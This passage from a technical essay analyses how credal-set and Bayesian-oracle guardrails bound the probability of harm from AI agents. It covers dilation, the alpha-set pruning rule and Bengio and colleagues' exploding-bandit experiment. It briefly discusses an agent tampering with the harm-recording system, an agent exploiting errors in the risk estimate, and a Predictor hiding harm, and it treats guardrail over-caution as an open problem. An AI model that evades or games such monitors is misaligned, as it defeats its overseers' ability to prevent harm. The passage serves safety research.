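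After 10 readings, the contamination formula has a numerator of 0.0010001 and a denominator of 0.000976 + 0.001, so the bound is about 0.51. After 20 readings, the nominal model's term in the denominator is less than a millionth, and the bound is about 0.999. The density-ratio bound doesn't change, because P0(H | b) is still 0.0001.

| Readings | Nominal probability of the data | Contamination | Total variation | Density ratio |
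|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.0011 |

The bounds in the first two columns are the same for every possible sequence of readings. A gate that uses a contamination set and a threshold of 0.01 would block the action from the fourth reading onwards, whatever the readings were.

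This happens because Q is a distribution over whole histories. For any sequence of ten readings, the set contains a Q that gives probability 1 to that sequence followed by harm. This Q starts with a weight of 0.001, but the nominal model gives the sequence a probability of only 1/1,024. Conditioning on the readings therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Q by 1,024, which makes it about as probable as the nominal model. A different sequence would favour a different Q in the set, so the arbitrary part of the mixture can fit any evidence.

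Making the set smaller barely helps. The bound depends on the ratio of ε to the nominal probability of the data, so halving ε allows only about one more yes-or-no reading before the bound becomes uninformative, and dividing it by a thousand allows about ten. A controller that logs a thousand such readings would need an ε of around 10^-303 to keep the bound under 0.01, and a set that small represents almost no uncertainty.

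The density-ratio set has the stable harm bound, even though it is hundreds of times wider than the contamination set on ordinary events. Before any data, the probability of an event with a nominal probability of 0.5 ranges from 0.083 to 0.917 in the density-ratio set and from 0.4995 to 0.5005 in the contamination set.

### When contamination and total variation raise the bound

Pelessoni and Vicig put contamination and total variation in one family, which they call *nearly-linear models*. Each takes a straight-line function of the nominal probability and cuts it off at 0 and 1:

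L(A) = max(m P0(A) + a, 0)

U(A) = min(m P0(A) + c, 1), where c = 1 − a − m

Contamination has m = 1 − ε and a = 0, and total variation has m = 1 and a = −δ. In the main branch of the family, where a is zero or negative and a + m lies between 0 and 1, conditioning a set gives another of the same kind with different constants. A contamination set stays one, but its ε grows to the width given by the previous section's formula. In the matched example, ten readings raise ε from 0.001 to about 0.506.

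Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, give a condition for dilation that covers the whole family. Leaving aside cases where a relevant bound reaches 0 or 1, an observation dilates H, at least weakly, if and only if for every result b

L(H) ≤ P0(H | not b) ≤ U(H)

For the upper end, the condition involves the cases where b does not happen because the overall probability of harm averages over them. The worst Q in the contamination set puts all its weight on b with harm. The resulting distribution attains both U(H) and U(H | b), and its probability of harm given not b is still P0(H | not b). U(H) is therefore a weighted average of U(H | b) and P0(H | not b), so if P0(H | not b) is below U(H), U(H | b) must be above it. The same argument works for total variation.

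For contamination sets, the condition is equivalent to an earlier one that uses the link D from the previous section, calculated under the nominal model:

−ε P0(not H) P0(not b) ≤ D(P0, b) ≤ ε P0(H) P0(not b)

If the nominal model treats harm and the observation as independent, D is zero and both inequalities hold. So if a designer adds a sensor they believe is irrelevant to a harm, it is guaranteed to widen the bound on that harm.

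The problem is worse still for rare harms, because a reading can raise the bound even when the nominal probability of harm after it is zero. Suppose that under the nominal model half of all readings are green and harm never follows a green reading. With the figures above, the contamination bound after green is 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002, up from 0.0011. The bound rises because Q still allows harm after green, and conditioning on a reading with probability one half roughly doubles Q's share. In this example, any reading with a nominal probability below about 0.91 raises the bound, whatever the nominal probability of harm after it.

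Rounding the readings doesn't always prevent dilation. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that if harm is independent of the readings under the nominal model, and certain bounds stay above zero, every coarser version of the observation also dilates harm, at least weakly. Independence isn't always needed. In one of their examples, an event's probability ranges from 0.405 to 0.705, and a three-valued observation widens the range to 0.09–1, 0–1 or 0.17–0.83, depending on the value. If the observer can't tell the first two values apart, the range after seeing either is 0.29–0.96, which still contains the original range. Merging either of the other two pairs also leaves the event dilated.

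When none of the conditional ranges reaches 0 or 1, the width increases least after the most probable result, so rounding a detailed log to a few common values loosens the bound less than reporting the full log would. If a status light is green 99 per cent of the time, for example, the contamination bound after a green light is about 0.0011. Pelessoni and Vicig found that the opposite of dilation, in which the range narrows after every result, is very hard to obtain in these models.

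### Why density-ratio sets don't dilate

The density-ratio upper bound rises after a result b only if P0(H | b) is greater than P0(H). No single distribution makes harm more probable after every result, so the upper bound must fall or stay the same after at least one. By the same reasoning, the lower bound must rise or stay the same after at least one result. The proof works for any nominal model and any observation whose results all have positive nominal probability.

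The harm bound from a density-ratio set can still change with evidence. Suppose an alarm sounds 2.6 per cent of the time under the nominal model and raises the nominal probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.002, while silence lowers it to about 0.00005. With k = 11, the density-ratio bound goes from 0.0011 to about 0.022 after an alarm and about 0.00055 after silence. The contamination bound rises to about 0.04 after an alarm, but silence lowers it only from 0.00110 to 0.00108, because most of it is ε, which silence does not remove.

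This immunity requires a limit in both directions. The *pari-mutuel model*, another nearly-linear set, also caps how far a member can exceed the nominal probability, with U(A) = min(1, (1 + δ)P0(A)). With δ = 10, its starting bound on harm is 0.0011, the same as the others, but a single yes-or-no reading makes the bound vacuous. This happens because a member can give zero probability to every harmless way of getting the reading that arrived, which makes harm certain given that reading. The density-ratio set rules this out because its limit on relative odds prevents a member from making some outcomes vastly less likely than others.

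Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved a converse in Theorem 4.1 of *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. Among neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution, only density-ratio sets are immune to dilation. The theorem applies only when the nominal model is uniform, which no sensible model of blackouts is, and when the neighbourhood treats all outcomes alike. Without that symmetry it would be false. For example, engineers could allow a factor of 2 for outcomes they have tested heavily and 50 for the rest. The odds behind the overall harm bound would still lie between the lowest and highest odds after the separate results, so at least one result wouldn't raise the bound. The theorem also needs enough outcomes. With only three, any informative observation has at least one result that identifies the outcome exactly, which prevents dilation for every shape of set.

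Short lists of models can also be immune to dilation, like the pair in Stewart and Nielsen's example of distention without dilation. Conditioning a density-ratio set on any data gives another density-ratio set with the same k, so the range of probabilities for an event is never wider than (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.83 for k = 11.

Immunity to dilation also matters when several teams work from the same set. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's posterior probability for an event, those posteriors must be equal. In *Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation*, Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld (2017) extended this result to sets of distributions. They showed that, under some topological assumptions, people cannot have common knowledge that their posterior sets differ unless dilation is present, and used this to derive an agreement result for density-ratio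 sets. With contamination sets, two safety teams that had read different logs might keep disagreeing openly even though neither had made a mistake.

### What immunity costs

If the nominal model gives an event a probability of zero, so does every member of a density-ratio set, because k times zero is zero. An event with a nominal probability of one in a billion gets a bound of about 11 in a billion. The set can change the relative weights of outcomes to which the nominal model gives substantial probability, but it adds almost nothing for outcomes the model leaves out. When realizability fails, the main danger is a failure nobody thought of, and a density-ratio set repeats the nominal model's mistake of giving that failure little or no probability. A contamination set gives every possible event a bound of at least ε.

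Suppose again that the true probability of a blackout is 0.05, because of an unknown fault, while the nominal model gives 0.0001. A contamination set covers the truth if ε is 0.05. A density-ratio set would need a k of about 526, and the probability of any event with a nominal probability of 0.5 would then range from roughly 0.002 to 0.998.

Assuming that a sensor is irrelevant also becomes dangerous. For example, a warning light might come on once in 10,000 actions and always be followed by harm, although the nominal model treats the two as independent. When the light comes on, the density-ratio bound stays at 0.0011, which is far too low, and the gate allows the action. The contamination bound rises to about 0.91, and the gate correctly blocks the action. However, the contamination bound would rise just as much after any other equally rare reading, so the rise doesn't show that the light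 predicts harm.

The restriction tightens as records get longer. Take a nominal model in which each reading is an independent yes or no with probability 0.5, and an alternative in which yes has probability 0.51. After n readings, the two models' odds on "all yes" against "all no" differ by a factor of (0.51/0.49)^n, which passes 11 at the 60th reading. From then on, a density-ratio set with k = 11 over whole histories excludes the alternative, which most engineers would call nearly identical to the nominal model. The contamination set also excludes the pure alternative once the record is long enough, but it contains a mixture that gives the alternative a weight of 0.001, and updating on enough data will bring that mixture very close to the alternative. To express doubt about a rate with a density-ratio set, the engineers need a nominal model that already spreads its weight over many rates.

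### Contaminating each step instead of the whole history

In machine learning, contamination often applies to a single example, but *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) applies it to distributions fitted to whole datasets. The paper considers a model trained on several datasets, each from a different source, and then used on data from a new one. It fits a distribution to each dataset, contaminates each distribution, and takes all mixtures of the results. The lower probability of an event A is then the smallest value of (1 − ε)P(A) across the fitted distributions P, where each may have its own ε. The paper uses this set to bound the trained model's expected error, assuming that the new examples are independent draws from one member of the set. The guarantees therefore still require realizability at the level of the set, because they cover a new source only if its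 distribution is a member.

If successive examples are independent under every member of such a set, past examples don't change any member's probability of harm on the next one. With the figures from the matched comparison, the gate's bound therefore stays at 0.0011 after any number of readings. An adversary who can choose a new Q at every step can't raise the bound either, because Q has a weight of only 0.001 at each step and can't gain weight by predicting the earlier data.

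This stability has two disadvantages. Observations never change the set, so a hundred harmful outcomes in a row would leave the bound on the next action at 0.0011. The uncertainty added at each step also accumulates over long plans. For a plan of 1,000 steps, each with a nominal harm probability of 0.0001, contaminating the whole history once gives a starting bound of about 0.096 on the probability of harm at some point in the plan, while contaminating every step gives about 0.67.

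Caprio and colleagues also describe a differently shaped set, which uses the data to cap each outcome's probability. Each cap is the highest probability that any fitted distribution gives the outcome, divided by the largest such figure across all outcomes. In their example with three outcomes, the highest probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the caps are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The second outcome can then have any probability from 0 to 1 before anyone has observed anything. The division would be a serious problem for rare harms in a detailed model. If no single outcome has a probability above 0.001, dividing makes each cap at least 1,000 times the outcome's highest probability, and a harm event whose outcomes' highest probabilities add up to 0.0001 gets a bound of at least 0.1. Describing the same world in finer detail could therefore make the gate stricter without any new information about the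 danger.

### Matching the shape to the doubt

Contamination is a good choice when the nominal model may be worthless a small fraction of the time, for example because an attacker has spoofed the sensors or somebody has loaded the wrong configuration file. Nobody can say what happens in those cases, so the set allows every Q. Contamination works best if the gate conditions on a short status report whose usual value is very probable, since conditioning on a full log will make the bound vacuous.

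Total variation is the natural choice when engineers have a guarantee about a simulator's accuracy, such as a proof that its probability for any event is within 0.001 of the real one. The guarantee is useful for a single prediction, but it is of little use once the gate conditions on data whose probability under the simulator is smaller than the error bound. It therefore makes more sense to get a new guarantee for the current situation than to condition the old one.

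A density-ratio set works best when the possibilities are known but their weights are uncertain. In the first section, the average probability of harm across the three power-grid models was 0.00218. Suppose the engineers think their equal starting weights could be off by a relative factor of 5. The worst case multiplies the weight of model C, the one with the misconfigured relay, by 5. The harm bound is then 0.143 before the load readings and 0.0098 after them, just under the threshold of 0.01. The action passes as long as the factor is no more than about 5.1, so the engineers can debate whether their weights could be off by more than that. With no limit on the weights, the bound was 0.2.

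Putting the density-ratio limit on the weights does not always prevent dilation. It does in the grid example because the probability of harm in each model does not depend on the load readings. Dilation can return if the same reading changes the probability of harm differently in different models. For example, in one of the two monitor models from the previous section, all the harm follows an alarm, and in the other it all follows silence. With equal weights and k = 11, the bound is 0.01 before a reading and about 0.018 after either one. A density-ratio set over outcomes instead of weights, built around the average of the two models, would not dilate, but its bound would be 0.1 from the start.

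Neither version of the density-ratio set accounts for a fault outside the models. Engineers could cover such faults separately by assuming that something nobody has modelled will cause harm during any one action with probability at most 0.0001, whatever the record so far. This allowance, a contamination of a single step, raises the grid bound from 0.0098 to 0.0099. A longer log cannot inflate the allowance or correct it, so the engineers would have to justify the 0.0001 with evidence other than the readings, such as the history of unexplained failures on similar grids.

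## Choosing how many models to keep

Engineers can start with a long list of rival world models instead of a neighbourhood around one trusted model. They give each model a prior weight and update the weights on the data. The gate then uses the highest probability of harm among the models that remain credible, so the engineers have to choose a minimum weight for keeping a model. They may drop the true model if they keep too few, but if they keep too many, some model will predict disaster for almost any action.

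Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proved several bounds for gates of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and tested them in a small simulation. They compare the problem to a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but acting on the committee's most pessimistic estimate can never understate the danger. Real models are not equally credible, so the bounds also use each model's *weight*, its posterior probability given the data.

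### One cautious model, given enough data

The simplest bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The gate multiplies each model's weight by the probability of harm that the model gives the proposed action. The model with the largest product is the *cautious model*, and the gate uses that model's probability of harm as the bound. After enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm (Proposition 3.3).

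Write w* and h* for the true model's weight and probability of harm, and w and h for the cautious model's. The proof is one line:

w* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w* × h*

The left-hand inequality holds because, with enough independent data, the true model has the largest weight on the list. This follows from a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949. The right-hand inequality holds because the cautious model has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*.

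In the power-grid example from the first section, the products are the contributions to the average: 0.00009 for model A, 0.00009 for B and 0.00200 for C, the model with the misconfigured relay. C has the largest product, so it is the cautious model. The bound is therefore 0.2, and a gate with a threshold of 0.01 blocks the action. If further readings pushed C's weight below about 0.0005, C would no longer have the largest product, and the bound would drop at once from 0.2 to 0.001 or less.

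The proposition guarantees that the bound eventually holds, but engineers can't tell from the readings whether it holds yet. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true model grows at a constant average rate, which is small when a rival makes similar predictions. If a relay fails on 1 per cent of its operations and a rival model predicts 2 per cent, it takes about 2,200 operations, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rival.

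The proposition also requires the true model to be on the list. In the paper's example, a fair coin generates the data, but the only models with any prior weight give heads a probability of p or 1 − p. If p is 0.6, a typical imbalance of 100 between heads and tails after 10,000 tosses puts the odds in favour of one model above 10^17 to 1. Yet both models are equally wrong, and the favoured model changes infinitely often. If an action were harmless under one model and deadly under the other, the gate could keep switching between confident approval and confident refusal forever.

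### A bound that holds from the first reading

An AI agent's observations are not independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next and it changes its behaviour as it learns. The true model's weight therefore may not approach 1. Bengio and colleagues rely on a weaker result, Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, where δ is the chance of failure that the engineers are willing to accept.

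The proof treats 1 divided by the true model's weight like a share price. If the true model generates the data, the expected price never rises from one step to the next, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is then at most δ. If that probability were higher, a buyer could expect to profit by selling when the price reached that level.

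With 1,024 equally likely models, each starts with a weight of about 0.00098. If δ is 0.05, the true model's weight stays above about 0.000049 for the whole run with probability at least 0.95.

In general, this limit is the best possible. Suppose the true model assigns probability 0.05 to an alarm on the first reading, a rival model assigns it probability 1, and both assign the same probabilities to all later readings. The alarm sounds one time in 20. When it does, the odds on the true model against its rival fall by a factor of 20, and no later reading can restore them.

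Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm:

true probability of harm ≤ largest (weight × probability of harm) / (δ × prior weight of the true model)

The products in the numerator include the true model's, so the largest is at least w* × h*. Since w* is at least δ times the prior, dividing the largest product by δ times the prior gives at least h*.

The bound is correct but close to useless. With 1,024 equally likely models and δ at 0.05, the division multiplies the largest product by 20,480. A single model with a weight of 0.001 that predicts certain harm is enough to push the bound to 20.48, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. More data wouldn't fix this. Even if the true model ended up with nearly all the weight, the bound would be about 20,480 times the true probability of harm, and a gate at 0.01 would pass only actions whose true probability of harm was below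 about one in two million.

### Dropping the models that data have discredited

The stronger bound removes the multiplier by shortening the list. The engineers rank the models by weight and keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. The models they keep form the *α-set*, and the harm bound is the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same rule for an AI that learns by copying a demonstrator and asks for help when its top models disagree.

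The α-set always contains the top-ranked model. It is finite even if the original list is infinite, because each further model that qualifies multiplies the running total of weight by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1.

Proposition 4.4 gives the condition for keeping the true model. If

α < δ × prior weight of the true model

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model belongs to the α-set at every step. This follows from the limit on how far its weight can fall. The weight stays above α, and the combined weight of the models ranked above it, plus its own, is never more than 1, so it always qualifies. Proposition 4.5 is then immediate, because the highest probability of harm in a set that contains the true model can't be lower than the true model's.

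In the grid example, A's share of the running total at its rank is 1, B's is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and C's is 0.01. Each model had a prior weight of one third. Engineers who want the guarantee to hold with probability 0.95 need α below 0.0167. If they set it at 0.016, they drop C, the bound is 0.001, and the gate allows the action. Engineers who want 0.97 need α below 0.01, so they keep C, the bound is 0.2, and the gate blocks the action. The evidence is the same in both cases. The probability of 0.95 means only that if C is the true model, the engineers will get data that lead them to drop it at most 5 per cent of the time.

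For a list of 1,024 equally likely models, this is what different values of α guarantee, and how many models survive before any data arrive:

| α | Guaranteed probability of always keeping the true model | Models kept at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | about 0.95 | 1,024 |
| 0.0005 | about 0.49 | 1,024 |
| 0.001 | none | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | none | 100 |
| 0.1 | none | 10 |
| 1 | none | 1 |

When all the weights are equal, the model ranked nth has 1/n of the running total, so the engineers keep about 1/α models, and how they break ties determines which ones. At α = 0.1, they start with ten arbitrary models, and the true one has about a 1 per cent chance of being among them. At the α that gives 95 per cent coverage, they start with every model and drop one only when its weight falls to about a twentieth of its starting value.

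This kind of pruning doesn't prevent dilation. In one of the two monitor models from earlier, all the harm follows an alarm, and in the other it all follows silence. Both give an alarm the same probability, so their weights stay equal after either reading. Any α up to 0.5 keeps both models, and the bound still rises from 0.01 to 0.02 after either reading. A larger α keeps only one, chosen by the tie-break, and if it is the wrong one, the gate's bound is zero after the dangerous half of the readings. Only information about harm itself can distinguish the two models. The first accident would do so, but it takes 100 actions on average to occur.

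Keeping many models is clearly useful against one hazard, an agent tampering with the system that records harm. Suppose one model predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system *records* harm. While the recorder works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If an agent disables the recorder, the data start to favour the second model, and the first may lose most of its weight. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α very probably keeps both models until the recorder is disabled. If the first model counts tampering as harm, the gate can block the first attempt to tamper.

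### The exploding bandit

The paper's experiment uses a *bandit*, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms without knowing which has the highest average reward. Each of the 10 arms has a random list of ten features, present or absent, which the agent can see. Another random list, hidden from the agent, determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely models, one for each of the 2^10 possible hidden lists, and updates their weights after each reward. It picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards.

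Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate a user whose goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They set the limit at the average reward expected of the best of the ten arms, which is roughly 4. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 4 then causes an explosion about half the time, compared with about 16 per cent of the time for an average of 3 and 2 per cent for an average of 2. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail, the paper's word for a gate, refuses all ten arms.

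They compared four guardrails across 10,000 episodes, at several thresholds for the highest acceptable probability of harm.

| Guardrail | Probability of harm it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True model ("cheating") | The true model's, which a real gate could not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average | The weighted average over all models | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true model |
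| Cautious model (Proposition 3.3) | That of the model with the largest product | About as conservative as the α-set with a small α |
| α-set (Proposition 4.5) | The highest in the α-set | Depends strongly on α |

Even with perfect knowledge, agents die at a threshold of 0.1 because a risk that is acceptable for one action can become unacceptable when repeated over an episode. An agent that ran a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps would die in 93 per cent of episodes, as the paper notes.

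With α close to 1, the α-set guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. Taking these risks increased reward up to a point, since the arms with the highest rewards are also the explosive ones. At a threshold of 0.1, the highest values of α began to reduce reward, because the agent died too early to earn any. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. A more lenient threshold didn't fix this. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

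The near-total refusal at small α is easy to reproduce from the set-up. An arm typically has five features, and one of the 1,024 models says that all five pay. Under that model the average reward is 5, and the arm explodes about 84 per cent of the time. With the explosion limit at 4, the guardrails' first decisions can be calculated before the agent has learnt anything:

| Threshold | Arms truly below it | Arms the average allows | Arms allowed with all 1,024 models kept | Episodes in which all ten arms are refused at once |
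|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 38% | 5.5% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 90% |

The last column shows the guardrail that keeps all 1,024 models. At a threshold of 0.1, more than half the arms are safe enough, but this guardrail ends most episodes before the first pull. The agent then gets no data, so the pessimistic models never lose weight. The cautious-model guardrail makes the same first decisions because, when all the weights are equal, the model with the highest probability of harm has the largest product.

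Bengio and colleagues also measured how tight the α-set's bound is. They let an agent pull arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no refusals or deaths, and compared the bound with the true probability of harm. The bound was at or above the true probability more often than the theorem requires, and by a wide margin for larger values of α, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms that explode half the time, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. This makes sense because an arm is dangerous only if many of its features add to the reward, and a model that is wrong about which features do so will usually count fewer of them. Anyone testing a gate of this kind should therefore score it on the dangerous actions, not on its average over all actions.

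The 2024 version of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* set a new explosion limit in each episode, equal to the best arm's average reward. That arm therefore always exploded half the time, and an α near 1 led to early death and little reward. In the 2025 version, raising α increases reward up to a point. The effect of a lax gate on reward thus depends on how the experimenters define harm, but in both versions a small α stops the agent from doing much.

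In this experiment, the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024. The useful settings have a "middling" α, which by any ordinary reading is far above that, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover them. They also don't clearly outperform the weighted average, which is simpler to compute. The experiment is a favourable case, because the true model is always on the list, its prior weight is known, and a computer can calculate every posterior weight exactly.

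### Guessing the prior weight of the truth

To set α, the engineers need a lower limit on the prior weight of a model they can't identify. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda list this among the main weaknesses of their results and say they can offer no general guidance, since the answer depends entirely on the prior. They also say the realizability assumption is infeasible in many contexts. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, his blog post about the guardrail paper, Bengio states the requirement more mildly, as "a sufficiently broad prior".

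A prior that covers more models has to give each of them less weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's plan for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If every extra bit of description halves a model's prior weight, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe starts at about 8 × 10^-31, and 95 per cent coverage requires an α below about 4 × 10^-32. A false model of 40 bits starts with far more weight, and the engineers can't drop it until its weight has fallen by a factor of more than 10^19. An accurate model of a power grid would take many more than 100 bits to describe, so α would have to be even smaller.

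Calculating such weights is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them, and they acknowledge that approximating the α-set is much harder than approximating the posterior. An estimate can be very accurate for the leading models but wrong by a factor of a thousand for a model with a weight of 10^-30, and the bound may depend on that model. Bengio and colleagues also worry that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. One of the co-authors, introducing the work on an online AI-safety forum, described it as basically mathematics plus some toy experiments, and agreed with the likely objection that getting a Bayesian oracle is the hard part. He suggested thinking of the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

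### Why over-caution is the first open problem

Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems, and the first is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. They observe that some simple theories might predict harm from harmless actions and still be consistent with any amount of data.

Suppose a model agrees with the true model about everything that has happened on the grid, but also predicts that switching out line 7, which nobody has ever done, will cause a blackout. If this prediction adds 10 bits to the description, the model starts with 1/1,024 of the true model's weight. All the data fit both models equally well, so the ratio never changes. Even after the readings have eliminated every other model, the one that predicts a blackout keeps a weight of about 0.00098. Dropping it requires an α above that figure. With δ at 0.05, the guarantee then holds only if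 the true model's prior weight was more than about 0.02, which is almost certainly not the case on a long list of models.

The gate therefore blocks switching out line 7, which prevents the one observation that could refute the alarmist model. Similar models exist for every other untried action. This seems to me a more serious obstacle than the computation required, since faster machines would only identify the alarmist models more reliably.

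The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when uncertainty makes its own plans risky.

### Models that cover only part of the world

Another of the six problems is that a complete theory of the data is too large to work with. Bounds that needed only partial explanations would be easier to compute and might also remove the need for a single model that gets everything right.

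*Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, a research poster by Burgess and Cohen, takes up this idea. In ordinary Bayesian updating, every model has to predict every observation, so a weather model also has to predict political events. A partial model can make no prediction for some observations. A partial weather model is *active* only when the next prediction concerns the weather, and developers can build, check and reuse it separately from the other models. Burgess and Cohen report a proof that if the list contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions converge to accuracy at the steps when that model is active. They also report a harm bound that holds with probability 1 − δ at those steps. They had not yet finished a third result, which would show that the bound eventually becomes tight and is the one that bears on over-caution.

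This weakens the realizability assumption, because the engineers need an accurate model of line failures in storms but not of the rest of the world. However, the guarantee applies only when an accurate model is active. If a blackout requires a storm, a software fault and an absent repair crew at the same time, accurate models of each may not provide an accurate model of the combination.

A partial model is also a credal set. The rule "after a storm warning, this line trips with probability between 0.01 and 0.02" is compatible with many distributions over everything else, and the set contains all of them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) treats partial models this way, as convex sets defined by computable limits on probabilities. It builds on a theorem of Kosoy's. For any countable family of partial models that meets her conditions, the theorem constructs a forecaster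 whose predictions converge to agreement with the models that are true of the data source. The theorem concerns forecasting, so a gate would still need a separate argument to derive a bound on harm from good forecasts.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why that step is difficult. AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, predicts almost as well as any computable predictor even if the true environment is not among its hypotheses, but the known results about the quality of its *actions* assume that it is (realizability). A weighted average of 1,024 equally likely models has a similar guarantee about prediction. If forecasters are penalized log2(1/p) bits each time something happens to which they gave probability p, the average's total penalty will never exceed that of the best model on the list by more than 10 bits, however long the run. The average could still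 give a blackout a probability of 0.001 when the best model gives it 0.9, because if the blackout happens, that one error adds only 9.8 bits to the gap between them.

### A single estimate instead of a set

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the Scientist AI proposal, moves away from taking the worst of several models. Its guardrail uses a single estimate from a neural network, the Predictor, which learns to approximate the posterior average. The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that hides harm. Under assumptions about the training process, the paper argues that this is improbable, because such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

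The guardrail also measures harm differently, by comparing the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. It withholds the output if acting raises the log-odds too much. If the limit allows the odds to double, an action that raises the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.18 passes, but one that raises it from one in a million to three in a million is blocked. The comparison avoids some needless refusals. If the Predictor assigns a high probability to a blackout whatever the system does, a fixed threshold blocks every action, but the comparison blocks only those that raise the odds beyond the limit. The comparison doesn't help with line 7. In a weighted average, the alarmist model has a weight of 0.00098 and adds less than 0.001 to the probability of harm, so the total could still be below a fixed threshold of 0.01. But if the risk of a blackout is otherwise one in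 a million, that addition multiplies the odds nearly a thousandfold, and the guardrail blocks the action.

The paper claims safety relative to the posterior and acknowledges that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the true model is missing. Its safety argument doesn't cover honest errors from a lack of data or computing power. Averaging can also hide a correct warning when the risk is already high. Suppose every model puts the probability of harm at 0.10 if the system abstains. One model, with a weight of 0.001, correctly predicts that acting makes harm certain, while the others predict no change. The average rises only to about 0.101, and the action passes. An α-set that kept the correct model would give a bound of 1.

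## Choosing the rule that updates the set

The harm bound depends on the rule used to update the credal set on evidence, as well as on the set's shape and size. The generalized Bayes rule conditions every member on the evidence and discards none. Statisticians and economists have proposed rules that give narrower ranges. Most of these rules compare how well the models predicted the evidence, so they help only if the models disagree about its probability. In the monitor example, every model assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm. Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and the likelihood-based rules therefore give a harm bound of 0.02 after either reading, the same as the generalized Bayes rule.

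Another small example separates the rules. A substation has three breakers, and exactly one is faulty, each with probability 1/3. An AI controller proposes to use breaker A, and harm follows if A is the faulty one. First, a diagnostic program reports that one of the other two breakers is sound. If B is faulty, the program can only report C, and if C is faulty, it can only report B. If A is faulty, both B and C are sound, and nobody knows how the program picks between them. Let t be the probability that it reports B in that case. The program then reports B with probability (1 + t)/3, and the probability of harm after that report is

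P(H | report B) = t / (1 + t)

The credal set contains one model for every t from 0 to 1. Before the report, every model assigns harm a probability of 1/3, so a gate with a threshold of 0.4 (far higher than any real gate would use) allows the action.

### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

The breakers are a version of the three prisoners problem, an old puzzle that the statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng use in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* to compare three rules. The generalized Bayes rule takes the highest value of a ratio. *Dempster's rule*, from the statistician Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s, takes the highest value of the numerator and of the denominator separately:

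U(H | b) = U(H and b) / U(b)

The *geometric rule*, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, does the same with the lowest values, and so starts from the lower probability:

L(H | b) = L(H and b) / L(b)

Under either rule, the other end of the range is 1 minus the corresponding figure for "not H".

If the program reports B, the generalized Bayes rule gives a probability of harm between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule divides the upper probability that A is faulty and the program reports B, which is 1/3, by the upper probability of that report, which is 2/3. This gives an upper probability of harm of 1/2, and the lower probability is also 1/2. The geometric rule gives a probability of 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the program reports C.

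The generalized Bayes rule therefore dilates harm. The other two rules cause *sure loss*, which means that the whole range moves above the old one after every result, or below it after every result:

L(H | b) > U(H) for every b, or U(H | b) < L(H) for every b

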